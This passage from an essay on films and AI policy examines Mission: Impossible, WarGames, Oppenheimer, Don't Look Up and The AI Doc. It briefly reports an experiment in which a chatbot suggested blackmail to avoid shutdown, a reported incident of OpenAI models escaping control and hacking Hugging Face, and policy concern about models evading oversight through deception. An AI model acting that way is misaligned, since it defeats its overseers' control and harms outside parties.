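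Fortune ran a careful report from the Associated Press on 30 October, then an inflated story by two of its own writers on 1 November. In *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. But they also noted that nobody had said when he watched the film, that the order had been months in the making, and that the technology had alarmed him beforehand. Readers who reached these details had good reason to doubt the headline.

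The Associated Press report mentioned the film as an aside in a story about briefings and fakes. On 2 November, Military.com reversed that emphasis in *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security After Watching the Newest 'Mission: Impossible' Movie* (2023), which described Biden as concerned by the fakes but "particularly alarmed" by the screening. TheBlaze attributed the claim to Biden himself, who had supposedly said that the film "further inspired" him to issue the order.

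Some writers were more careful in the text than in the headline:

- The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible* goes on to explain that the film was not the only thing that had persuaded him.
- Popverse's *Tom Cruise's Mission: Impossible influences how the US will regulate the development of AI* suggests in the text only that the film "might have had a slight influence".

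GameSpot's *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Increased President Biden's Worries About AI* and Dark Horizons' *"Mission: Impossible" Impacted A.I. Concerns* claimed only that the president's worries grew, which is close to what Reed said. GameSpot, The A.V. Club and TheBlaze all wrongly called Reed, the deputy chief of staff, the chief of staff.

These versions all go back to Reed's sentence. He had described Biden as worried on the day Biden signed the order, so it was easy to assume that the worry had led to it. The story also gave entertainment sites a political story about a film they were already covering, and gave opponents of the order a way to make it look silly. The columnist Millard joked that it might be the only presidential order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

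### What the White House was already doing

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Spring 2023 | Reed meets Tristan Harris; senior officials begin meeting two or three times a week about AI |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 30 May 2023 | Leading AI researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
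| June 2023 | Biden asks Barack Obama to help with AI policy, and meets campaigners in San Francisco |
| 12 July 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in the United States |
| 14 July 2023 | Hollywood actors join the writers on strike |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies accept voluntary safety commitments; the White House says it is developing an executive order |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies accept the commitments |
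| 26 October 2023 | Biden and his aides review the final order |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |

ChatGPT had far more to do with this activity than any film. A member of the government's AI advisory committee called the surge of interest in ChatGPT a "wake-up call" for federal officials, according to the television station KTVZ. The May meeting with chief executives took place ten weeks before *Dead Reckoning* opened, and CSET's *Summer of AI Action* lists it among the White House's main steps that year.

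Reed was also alarmed before the film came out. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how, in the spring of 2023, he began to think the public was not worried enough and invited Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology to the White House. Harris was known partly for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which may therefore have indirectly influenced the administration before Biden saw *Mission: Impossible*. However, Harris was only one of many people who advised the administration.

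Barack Obama was another influence on the order. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* reports that he had discussed the new AI tools with Biden in 2022, and that the two spoke by phone and met for lunch in June 2023. He then joined talks with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser. In Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*, an Obama aide says Obama also pressed leaders of the AI industry. Aides have an interest in stressing their employer's role, but this account at least describes work on the policy.

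On 21 July, the White House told reporters that it was developing an executive order. Only one weekend, 15 and 16 July, fell between the film's American release and that announcement. Biden might have watched the film then, or received an early copy, but by then his staff had been working on AI policy for months and had secured commitments from seven companies. Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023) reports that aides were also regularly showing Biden the latest AI applications.

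The film could still have affected the final text, because work on the order continued until late October. Biden's last review with his aides, planned for 30 minutes, lasted 70. After watching the film, in which an AI sinks a submarine, Biden might have asked for stronger language or a shorter deadline, but nobody who took part appears to have described such a request.

Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* criticized the order that week, arguing that "technology doomsayers" had won over the White House and that established companies had helped shape rules that would hold back new competitors. The essay discusses *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, but not *Dead Reckoning*.

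Crediting the film with a rise in public attention that summer would be just as hard. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since 2 May, and the actors walked out two days after *Dead Reckoning* opened. AI was a central dispute in the strikes, as PBS's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* noted. Strikers feared that studios would use AI to write scripts and copy performers, so entertainment reporters had good reason to write about AI regardless of the film. The film's takings also fell by 65% in its second weekend, when *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* opened.

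### What the order required

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and covers discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, fraud and immigration as well as safety.

The order's most forceful provision used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, their measures to protect the finished models from theft, and their safety test results. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

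Two passages in the order resemble the film. The order's definition of a dangerous model lists three examples of serious risks: help with making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control or oversight through deception. The Entity does the last of these aboard the submarine. The order also asked companies to report any tests of a model's ability to replicate or spread itself.

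The film is an unlikely source for either passage. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out the voluntary commitments of July, had already asked companies to pay attention to whether models could copy themselves or control physical systems. OpenAI had let outside researchers test GPT-4 for a similar ability before releasing it in March 2023. Officials could ask the companies and researchers they were meeting every week what might go wrong.

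The order would also have done little about the Entity, which began as a government's secret weapon. The order told officials to write guidelines for testing powerful models but exempted AI in national security systems, and its reporting rules were for companies. The provisions on labelling AI-generated material are closer to the scene with the imitated voice, but Boak and O'Brien traced those provisions to fakes Biden had seen and heard in real life.

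Any influence the film had on the order was short-lived. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Later that month he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, according to the Federal Register (2025).

### Reagan and WarGames

President Ronald Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* (1983) is a much better example of a film affecting policy. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Thinking he has found a game, he nearly starts a nuclear war.

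Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, which cites the Reagan Library's list of films he viewed. Four days later, at a White House meeting with cabinet members and members of Congress, he put down his notes and started to recount the plot, while several of those present tried not to smile. Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016) describes the scene, and MEL Magazine retells it in an oral history of the film.

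When he had finished, Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out. A week later he told the president that "the problem is much worse than you think".

In an extract from the book on the Barnes & Noble website, Kaplan writes that the question led to memos, working groups and studies. These ended 15 months later in a directive, NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. It created a national policy for protecting telecommunications and computer systems, put a cabinet-level group in charge of it, and gave the secretary of defence a leading role.

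Unlike Reed's anecdote, this account has a recorded screening date, a specific question that Reagan asked in front of witnesses, and a named general who went away to answer it. Reagan's directive came afterwards, whereas Biden's staff may have begun work on his order before he saw *Dead Reckoning*. Vessey's answer also suggests that people in the government already understood the danger, and that the film contributed by prompting Reagan to ask about it.

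Some caution is still warranted because popular retellings, including New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, rely heavily on Kaplan, who published his book more than 30 years after the event. Computers were also spreading quickly in the early 1980s, so some directive on protecting them might have come without the film.

*WarGames* is also partly about losing control of a machine, because NORAD's computer keeps trying to win its game with real missiles. But Reagan asked about the intruder, and his directive dealt with computer security. Even in this well-documented case, the film did not lead to a policy on AI, and there appears to be no equally well-sourced account of another senior official changing AI policy because of a film or series.

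### The Final Reckoning

The sequel, *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, opened in the United States on 23 May 2025. In the film, the Entity has taken over computer networks around the world, including systems for launching nuclear weapons, and threatens to wipe out humanity. The film grossed about $599 million worldwide, slightly more than *Dead Reckoning*'s $571 million.

Critics noticed that the film was about AI, but some thought it was as much about cinema. Gunning (2025), in *Impossible Reality*, thought it echoed warnings that AI would extinguish human creativity. The BFI's reviewer, in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, thought the Entity also stood for computer-generated effects and streaming, since Hunt's team has to fight it with offline technology and the climax is a chase between old biplanes.

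No official appears to have said the sequel changed their mind about AI, even though its plot was more alarming and its audience was probably about as large. The first film became a political story because an aide mentioned it to reporters who were writing about Biden's new AI order. By May 2025 Trump had revoked that order, and Biden's film-watching was no longer news.

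## Oppenheimer and Don't Look Up as comparisons for AI

Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who led the work on the first atomic bombs, opened in cinemas nine days after *Dead Reckoning*. Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* (2021) is a satire about a comet, which McKay meant to stand for climate change. Neither film is about AI, but people who warn about AI have borrowed from both. A foreign minister spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment" at a conference on autonomous weapons, and Max Tegmark used the plot of *Don't Look Up* to attack complacency about superintelligence. The films were clearly useful to people who already worried about AI, but it is much harder to show that they made anyone else worry.

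### What Nolan said about AI

*Oppenheimer* follows J. Robert Oppenheimer to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that he directed, and to the first test of an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later the United States bombed Hiroshima. Much of the film is about the aftermath. Oppenheimer wanted international control of nuclear technology and opposed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In 1954, after 19 days of hearings, a government panel refused to restore his security clearance.

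Nolan's reasons for making Oppenheimer concerned nuclear weapons. In an interview with Mecklin (2023) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, two months before the film's release, he recalled his fear of nuclear war as a teenager in 1980s England. He later learned that scientists at Los Alamos had gone ahead with the first atomic bomb test even though they could not completely rule out that it would set fire to the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. He said he did not make films to send a message. He shot Oppenheimer in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

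AI came up at a panel discussion after a preview of *Oppenheimer* in New York on 15 July 2023. According to The Verge Today, most of the audience were scientists, and the moderator asked what Silicon Valley might learn from the film. In Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*, Nolan says that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment". He said they were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences.

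Nolan credited the phrase to these researchers but named none of them, so it is unclear who used it first. The comparison is older than the film, which gave journalists a timely reason to write about it. A producer of *Person of Interest* likened the race to build AI to the Manhattan Project in 2014. In an Alta Journal piece about the film, Jennet Conant recalls a New York Times article in which Sam Altman compared the scale of his project to that of the bomb effort.

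Rolling Stone UK's headline presented the researchers' description as Nolan's own warning. His own warning was about accountability. He feared that people would treat an AI as separate from whoever built or used it, and so escape blame for what it did, even if armed forces put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. He had noticed people in the film business avoiding responsibility for algorithms in the same way, and he connected this to Hollywood's labour disputes, two days after the actors' union had called a strike. Quartz reports him saying that some technology experts were petrified of AI getting out of hand, but he spoke of AI as a tool whose owners should answer for it.

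Several outlets, including Syfy Wire, covered the panel. It is impossible to tell how much the coverage added to public attention to AI, because the strikes, *Mission: Impossible* and the White House's work on President Biden's order were also in the news that month.

### Altman's complaint

On *Oppenheimer*'s opening weekend, Sam Altman posted that he had hoped the film would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but it "really missed the mark on that". Elon Musk agreed, as NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* reports. Many people made fun of Altman. *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists* (2023), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, sums up the joke, which is that a man who builds a terrible weapon and is then hounded for it is an unlikely source of inspiration.

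Altman had a better point than his critics allowed. In the rest of the post, which LatestLY reproduces, he said that *The Social Network* (2010) had inspired startup founders. That film shows Mark Zuckerberg falling out with his friends and being sued by them, so if Altman is right about its effect, an unflattering story can still attract people to a profession. Altman had also taken *Her* as a model for a product. But he didn't mention AI in the post, and it doesn't show whether *Oppenheimer* made him more or less cautious.

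Others in the industry took the parallel more seriously. A month later someone organised a private screening whose audience included many people who work on AI. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, says the organiser asked him to speak because he had worked both on AI and at Los Alamos. This somewhat supports Nolan's claim that AI researchers saw themselves in the story.

### The phrase reaches Vienna

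In April 2024, seven weeks after *Oppenheimer* won the Academy Award for best picture, Austria held a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 144 states and more than 1,000 participants. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, said in his opening remarks, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation." He added that the time for preventive action was running out, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*.

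The phrase caught on with attendees and the press. The organisers repeated it in their closing summary, which Dawn quotes. A Bloomberg report republished by Fortune, *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* (Tirone, 2024), used it in the headline.

Nolan's researchers had used the phrase to ask what inventors should do about AI in general, whereas Schallenberg used it to ask governments to make law about one kind of weapon. Austria had wanted binding rules on these weapons for years, and there is no sign that the film influenced its position. The participants ended the conference by committing to work urgently for a legal instrument, and they might well have done so without the phrase.

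People kept using the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" long after the film had left cinemas. By August 2026, three years after the preview, TechRadar had reprinted Nolan's remark as a "quote of the day". Such examples don't show how common the phrase is in coverage of AI. A researcher could search a newspaper archive for it, since the wording is distinctive, but would need to check that each result was about AI.

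### How far AI resembles the bomb

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on who is in charge. The American government paid for the bomb, kept it secret and decided when to use it. Private companies build most advanced AI, sell it to the public and decide when to release it. Their executives therefore have more direct responsibility than Oppenheimer, who could only advise on the bomb's use. But they have less power to end the race than a president had to cancel the Manhattan Project, because if one company stopped work, its competitors would carry on.

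Another difference is that a bomb is only a weapon, while AI models also write software and help doctors, so a government that restricts them loses benefits as well as reducing dangers. This objection does not apply to Schallenberg's comparison, because he was talking about weapons. But autonomous drones can be small and cheap, while the first atomic bombs required a huge industrial programme, which makes his comparison less apt.

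Nuclear weapons are also a poor model for loss-of-control risk, because a bomb has no goals and does not resist its owners. The nearest equivalent is the possibility that the scientists' own experiment would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. But the physicists could calculate that risk, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was satisfied that such a fire could not happen. AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk that an advanced system would escape control, so they have to rely on arguments, tests of weaker systems and surveys of one another's opinions.

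The comparison is more useful on scientists' responsibility. According to Mecklin, Oppenheimer and others feared after the war that political leaders did not fully appreciate the danger of what they had made. Records of his security hearing later showed that he was excluded from government work mainly because he opposed the hydrogen bomb, not because he was disloyal. An AI researcher thinking of speaking out could learn from that. However, Oppenheimer warned the public after the bomb had killed people, whereas Hawking, Russell and their co-authors warned about superhuman AI in 2014, when nobody was close to building it. The comparison is also flattering, because an executive who invokes Oppenheimer suggests that he is one of the most important people of the century, even as he admits that his product is dangerous.

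The nuclear precedent is discouraging for international control of AI. The scientists' campaign to put nuclear technology under international control failed, and an arms race followed. Later treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because the plants that make the material for them are large and hard to hide. Training the biggest AI models also requires enormous data centres, which inspectors could find, but a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

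The timing of an "Oppenheimer moment" is also unclear. Schallenberg used the phrase for a time when governments could still prevent the harm. But Nolan told Mecklin that he was drawn to the subject by the idea that dangerous knowledge can't be put away once people have it. If AI is already at that stage, it is too late to prevent the harm, and people can only try to limit it.

### Tegmark's asteroid

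In *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers discover a comet that will hit Earth in about six months and kill everyone. They try to warn the American president and the public but have to compete with celebrity gossip. The government launches a mission to deflect the comet, then calls it back because a technology billionaire wants to mine the comet for rare minerals. Meanwhile, many people come to believe there is no comet. The mining plan fails and the comet hits Earth.

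*Don't Look Up* reached Netflix in December 2021. Netflix reported nearly 360 million hours of viewing in the first 28 days, enough for about 155 million complete viewings. That total made the film the service's second most popular at that point.

*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) is the best-known comparison between *Don't Look Up* and AI. TIME published the essay on 25 April 2023, 16 months after the film's release, so the film is very unlikely to have been the news peg. The open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Tegmark's institute had published in March, is a more likely one.

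Tegmark asks readers to imagine a large asteroid that half of astronomers give at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would presumably hurry to deflect it. He says that half of AI researchers think AI is at least that likely to cause extinction, but that the most influential responses have been "a combination of denial, mockery, and resignation". Tristan Harris had used the same survey figure in his talk the month before. When the survey asked a broader question about extinction from AI, the median answer was 5%.

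The rest of the essay answers 13 common responses to AI risk, each of which Tegmark rewrites as a remark about the asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the belief that machines can never match human intelligence. He replies that intelligence is information processing, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon does it. To people who think the danger is far off, he points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less.

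Some people expect AI to reach roughly human ability and stay there. Tegmark disagrees, repeating Irving Good's argument, which also appeared in the 2014 op-ed, that self-improving machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". He responds to the objection that language models are unlikely to improve themselves quickly by saying that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. People became far better at processing information by inventing printing and universities, without growing bigger brains, and he argues that an AI could likewise find a better design than the language model.

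Tegmark expects a superintelligent machine to drive people extinct as a side effect of pursuing some goal they cannot predict, not because it is evil. He compares this to the West African black rhino, which people wiped out without hating it, because they were cleverer and had other uses for its habitat and horns. He supports more work on bias, surveillance and lost jobs, but thinks it makes no sense to stay silent about extinction for the sake of these problems, since extinction would make them irrelevant.

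The closest match with the plot of *Don't Look Up* is the billionaire, whose reasoning Tegmark sees in people who oppose any attempt to prevent superintelligence because it could be so valuable. He agrees about the value, but only if researchers first learn to align such a system, which means giving it goals compatible with human flourishing. He is equally scathing about the claim that companies have already taken precautions. Older advice on avoiding an intelligence explosion would have warned against teaching a powerful AI to code, connecting it to the internet, letting outsiders build it into their own programs or starting an arms race, and he says the industry had done all four.

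### Why AI is unlike a comet

The astronomers in *Don't Look Up* can calculate the comet's path, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether AI poses any danger. The astronomers put the chance of impact at 99.78%, and the president suggests calling it 70%. No character has a good reason to doubt them, so everyone who does is a fool or a liar. A writer who applies this story to AI casts sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador as fools without having to show that they are wrong.

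Tegmark's asteroid partly avoids this problem, because it is much less certain to cause a disaster than the film's comet. A 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort, even if half the experts thought the true figure was lower. But an astronomer's 10% differs in kind from an AI researcher's, because it reflects the limits of measurement and new observations soon change it. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the small asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and within a week they had reduced it almost to zero.

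An AI researcher's estimate of risk is a judgement about machines that nobody has built yet, so it can't be checked by telescope as the astronomers' prediction can in *Don't Look Up*. A sceptic can reasonably give it less weight. Someone who shares Tegmark's fears can answer that this is a reason to act early, since conclusive evidence might arrive only after a system had escaped control. They disagree about how to act on opinions that nobody can check in time, and the film doesn't address that question.

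Tegmark notes that the scientists in *Don't Look Up* also have a workable plan. He admits that AI safety researchers have so far failed to produce a trustworthy one, which is why he wants a pause. Even if all governments accepted his warning, they would still have to decide what to do when the pause ended.

Finally, unlike AI, the comet in *Don't Look Up* is a natural threat. A critic writing for the European Center for Populism Studies argues that dread about the planet is easier to dramatize when people did not cause the crisis. This was already a weakness of the comet as a symbol of climate change, and it is also a weakness when the comet stands for AI. Tegmark is asking companies to stop building something they profit from, whereas the film's astronomers only want to deflect a comet. He does complain that technology companies fund most AI research, directly or indirectly, but that argument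 draws little on his asteroid comparison.

### Did the satire change minds about the climate?

Several studies examined whether *Don't Look Up* affected views on climate change. None of the research on the film concerns AI, but these studies give some idea of what a very popular satire can do for the cause it was made to help.

The most detailed study, Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people in April and May 2022, about four months after the film reached Netflix. Everyone answered questions about global warming, and those who had seen the film also rated how absorbed they had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to an earlier version of the study in Buckley, Clayton and colleagues' *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion* (2023), 23% of respondents had seen the film.

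Viewers who were highly absorbed in *Don't Look Up* were more worried about climate change than people who had not seen it, more motivated to act, more supportive of government action and more confident that they could help. But moderately absorbed viewers were less motivated and less confident than people who had not seen it. Merry and Payne suggest that only deep absorption stops viewers from arguing with a film's message.

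The results can't show that the film caused these differences. The 2023 report calls the study an experiment, but nobody randomly assigned people to watch the film. Viewers who already worried about the climate may have found it more absorbing, and strong Democrats did report more absorption than Republicans (an average of 4.1, against 3.4 to 3.6). In the later version, Merry and Payne write more cautiously of "associations", which they found among both Republicans and Democrats. In the earlier analysis, for example, the more absorbed Republican viewers were, the more they thought politicians should listen to climate scientists.

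Marshall and Lu report a less encouraging result in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, based on a national survey with over 2,700 responses. Support for immediate government action on climate was 1% higher among Democrats who had watched the film and 9% higher among independents, but 15% lower among Republicans. They do not explain in their short summary how they measured the change. Both studies could be right about Republicans if most of them disliked the film and a few became absorbed in it.

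McKay's team concluded that short videos would persuade more people than a feature film, according to *Why director Adam McKay believes we need humor to stave off disaster* (Rogers, 2025). The team had asked audience members whether *Don't Look Up* made them believe in climate change more or feel more likely to act. They had also made a short video in which the film's star, Leonardo DiCaprio, spoke about the climate. McKay then set up a studio to produce short videos.

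An experiment with 1,085 British adults offers some support for video, though not for satire. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* compared scientific information with climate fiction as text, audio or video. The video stories increased donations to environmental causes. They showed people deliberately acting on climate change in the present, which is closer to setting a good example than to giving a warning.

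Any effect may also fade. Howell (2014) followed British viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid* (2009). The film initially raised their concern and motivation to act, but neither increase lasted measurably, and viewers who intended to change their behaviour did not necessarily do so. Merry and Payne surveyed people only once, so they could not test whether the same happened with *Don't Look Up*.

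Don't Look Up has lasted better as a reference. In January 2022, an article in The Conversation said it was undeniably driving attention to climate change, and in 2025 Climate Outreach, a British charity, found that people in focus groups still named it when asked where they noticed the subject on screen. They remembered it as a film about the climate, although its script never mentions the climate. Much of the explanation of the allegory must therefore have come from publicity and commentary. For AI, that explanation has to come from essays such as Tegmark's, which far fewer people will have read than saw the film.

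## The AI Doc and the alarm of autumn 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is directly about AI risk and interviews people who think the technology could kill everyone. It came to Netflix in the United States on 15 September 2026, a week after a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic alarmed Congress with a public warning. The Netflix release cannot have caused that alarm, because the alarm came first, and the film's cinema audience that spring was too small to show up in a national poll.

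### A father questions the experts

Roher had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, a film about the Russian opposition leader. When he learned that his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, was expecting their first child, he began to doubt, mainly because of AI, that this was a good time to raise one. The 104-minute film follows him as he takes that worry to experts.

Muldowney and Bender's *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026) sorts his interviews into roughly four groups. He starts with people who expect disaster, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who speaks calmly of humanity's "abrupt extermination". Lindy then tells him she needs him to find some hope, so he talks to optimists, who picture machines doing the work while people follow their passions. Next he looks for people who can help him steer between the two. Finally, he decides that the heads of the AI companies hold all the power and questions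 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who co-founded Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never showed up.

TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* quotes executives who offer little comfort. Altman answers a request for reassurance with "That is impossible", and Dario Amodei says, "This train isn't going to stop." Roher ends up an "apocaloptimist", his word for someone who takes the dangers seriously but still has hope. The film argues for international coordination, more openness from companies, legal liability and adaptable rules, and compares these with earlier efforts to manage nuclear technology. It pays less attention to present-day harms, and *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* criticizes it for spending too little time on software that undresses people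 in photographs and on chatbots that have taught users how to kill themselves.

Roher's family provides the film's story, but the project also grew out of an earlier peak in public interest in AI, in 2023. The producers have said that Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology approached them after ChatGPT came out, and that they decided to make a film about AI after watching his talk "The A.I. Dilemma". Roher and Tyrell expected to spend a year on it but took three because the technology kept changing, and the film came out in time for the alarm of 2026.

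### How many people saw it

The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of its 57 reviews as favourable, but it grossed only $1.3 million. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 108,000 viewers, or 0.04% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. Even if all of them had changed their minds about AI, national opinion would have shifted by 0.04 of a percentage point, far less than a poll can detect.

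Far more people saw the trailer. It had 5.8 million YouTube views by 19 April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), more than 50 times the estimated number of cinema tickets. The article also describes a YouTube video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until its maker, Drew Spartz, replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it drew 10 million views. Views aren't directly comparable to ticket sales because a view can last only a few seconds, but these numbers suggest that Adam McKay's team had good reason to turn to short videos after *Don't Look Up*.

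Netflix could have greatly enlarged the audience for *The AI Doc*, but there is no published viewing figure for the film, only an upper limit for its first week. Netflix's weekly list of its ten most popular English-language films worldwide ranks them by "views", the total hours watched divided by the running time (ScreenCrush, 2026). *The AI Doc* arrived in the week of 14 to 20 September but did not make that week's list (The Futon Critic, *Netflix Top 10*, 2026). *Shrek* came tenth with 2.2 million views, so *The AI Doc* had at most about 2.2 million.

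That ceiling is still 20 times the cinema audience, and the true number could be anywhere below it. A film that had just joined Netflix's American service would also struggle to make a worldwide list. Netflix's half-yearly viewing report covers many more titles, but no edition will cover the whole of this period until 2027. The film did not, however, have the kind of opening that *The Social Dilemma* had in 2020. Harris had told the Associated Press he hoped *The AI Doc* would do for AI what that film had done for social media.

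### A campaign with a film attached

Harris's group, the Center for Humane Technology, treated the film as a way to recruit people. Its *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* asked readers to take friends, family and colleagues to the cinema, talk about the film using a discussion guide, and join a campaign called the Human Movement. Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, said the film gave people who had avoided the subject a safe place to face it together. The documentary ends with a QR code for a campaign website. That makes it an advocacy film, although its directors talk more about explaining AI than about changing the law.

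The release also gave the media an occasion to cover AI. Harris appeared on *Real Time with Bill Maher* that month to promote the Human Movement, and he and his colleague Aza Raskin spoke about AI in several other interviews. One such television appearance could easily have reached more people than the film did in its whole cinema run, so the publicity may have mattered more than the screenings. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of either.

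The campaign's demands are broad. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for people who have just watched the film, directs them to a plan with seven principles, the first of which is that companies should build AI safely and openly. Each principle has its own laws, design standards and social norms. This gives a worried viewer more to do than *Do You Trust This Computer?* did, but *Slaughterbots* had a demand that could be stated in one sentence.

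On the day of the Netflix release, the Center for Humane Technology published *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), which asked people to watch the film, share it with five others and host a screening. The Center hoped for "massive public pressure" that would change culture, law and incentives.

Other groups used the film to reach people in politics. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that educates the public about advanced AI, screened it at a Washington cinema on opening night. The programme in its *Screening of THE AI DOC* lists three speakers: the group's policy director, the founder of the youth campaign Encode, who appears in the film, and a representative of the campaign Humans First. It lists no members of Congress. Two months later, Siskind and Gormely (2026), in *The One Movie You Have to See*, told congressional staff that they needed to see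 the film and argued that Congress must not stay passive. Siskind is an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank better known for national security work.

Audiences sometimes focused on concerns other than the film's main fear. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that after a campus screening on 28 May, a panel turned from predictions of superintelligence to who benefits from how people build and use AI now.

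No member of Congress appears to have said publicly that they watched *The AI Doc*. Senator Bernie Sanders has connections with people in it, but they don't show that the film influenced him. He made a popular video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who features prominently in the trailer. He has also repeated a line the campaigner Connor Leahy uses in the film, that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. But Max Tegmark had been repeating it too, so Sanders could have picked it up without seeing the film. As in 2014 and 2015, a film and a politician's warnings drew on the same small circle of people.

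### What alarmed Congress

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, posted that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees backed him. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, attributes the frenzy to Coxon's post and does not mention the film. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) describes a similar rush of proposals from both parties on the same day.

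| Date in 2026 | The film | AI in politics |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Premiere at Sundance | |
| 27 March | Opens in American cinemas | |
| 23 July | | Two congressmen introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| By 18 August | The press reports the Netflix date | |
| 8 September | | Coxon posts his warning |
| By 11 September | | Dozens of members of Congress call for action; Sanders promises a bill |
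| 15 September | Arrives on Netflix | |
| 16 September | | Date set for a private Senate briefing |
| 23 September | | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil their bill |

The new bills had causes unrelated to the film's Netflix release. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). According to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), they acted because OpenAI had admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Sanders and Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence eight days after the Netflix release (PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils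 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)), but Sanders had announced it before the film came out there.

The Senate briefing was also arranged beforehand. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* says Sanders wanted senators from both parties to hear about the OpenAI incident and the wider dangers of AI. He invited Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the breach. None of the three is among the film's main interviewees. Unlike a documentary about experts' fears, Cotra could tell senators about something that had already happened.

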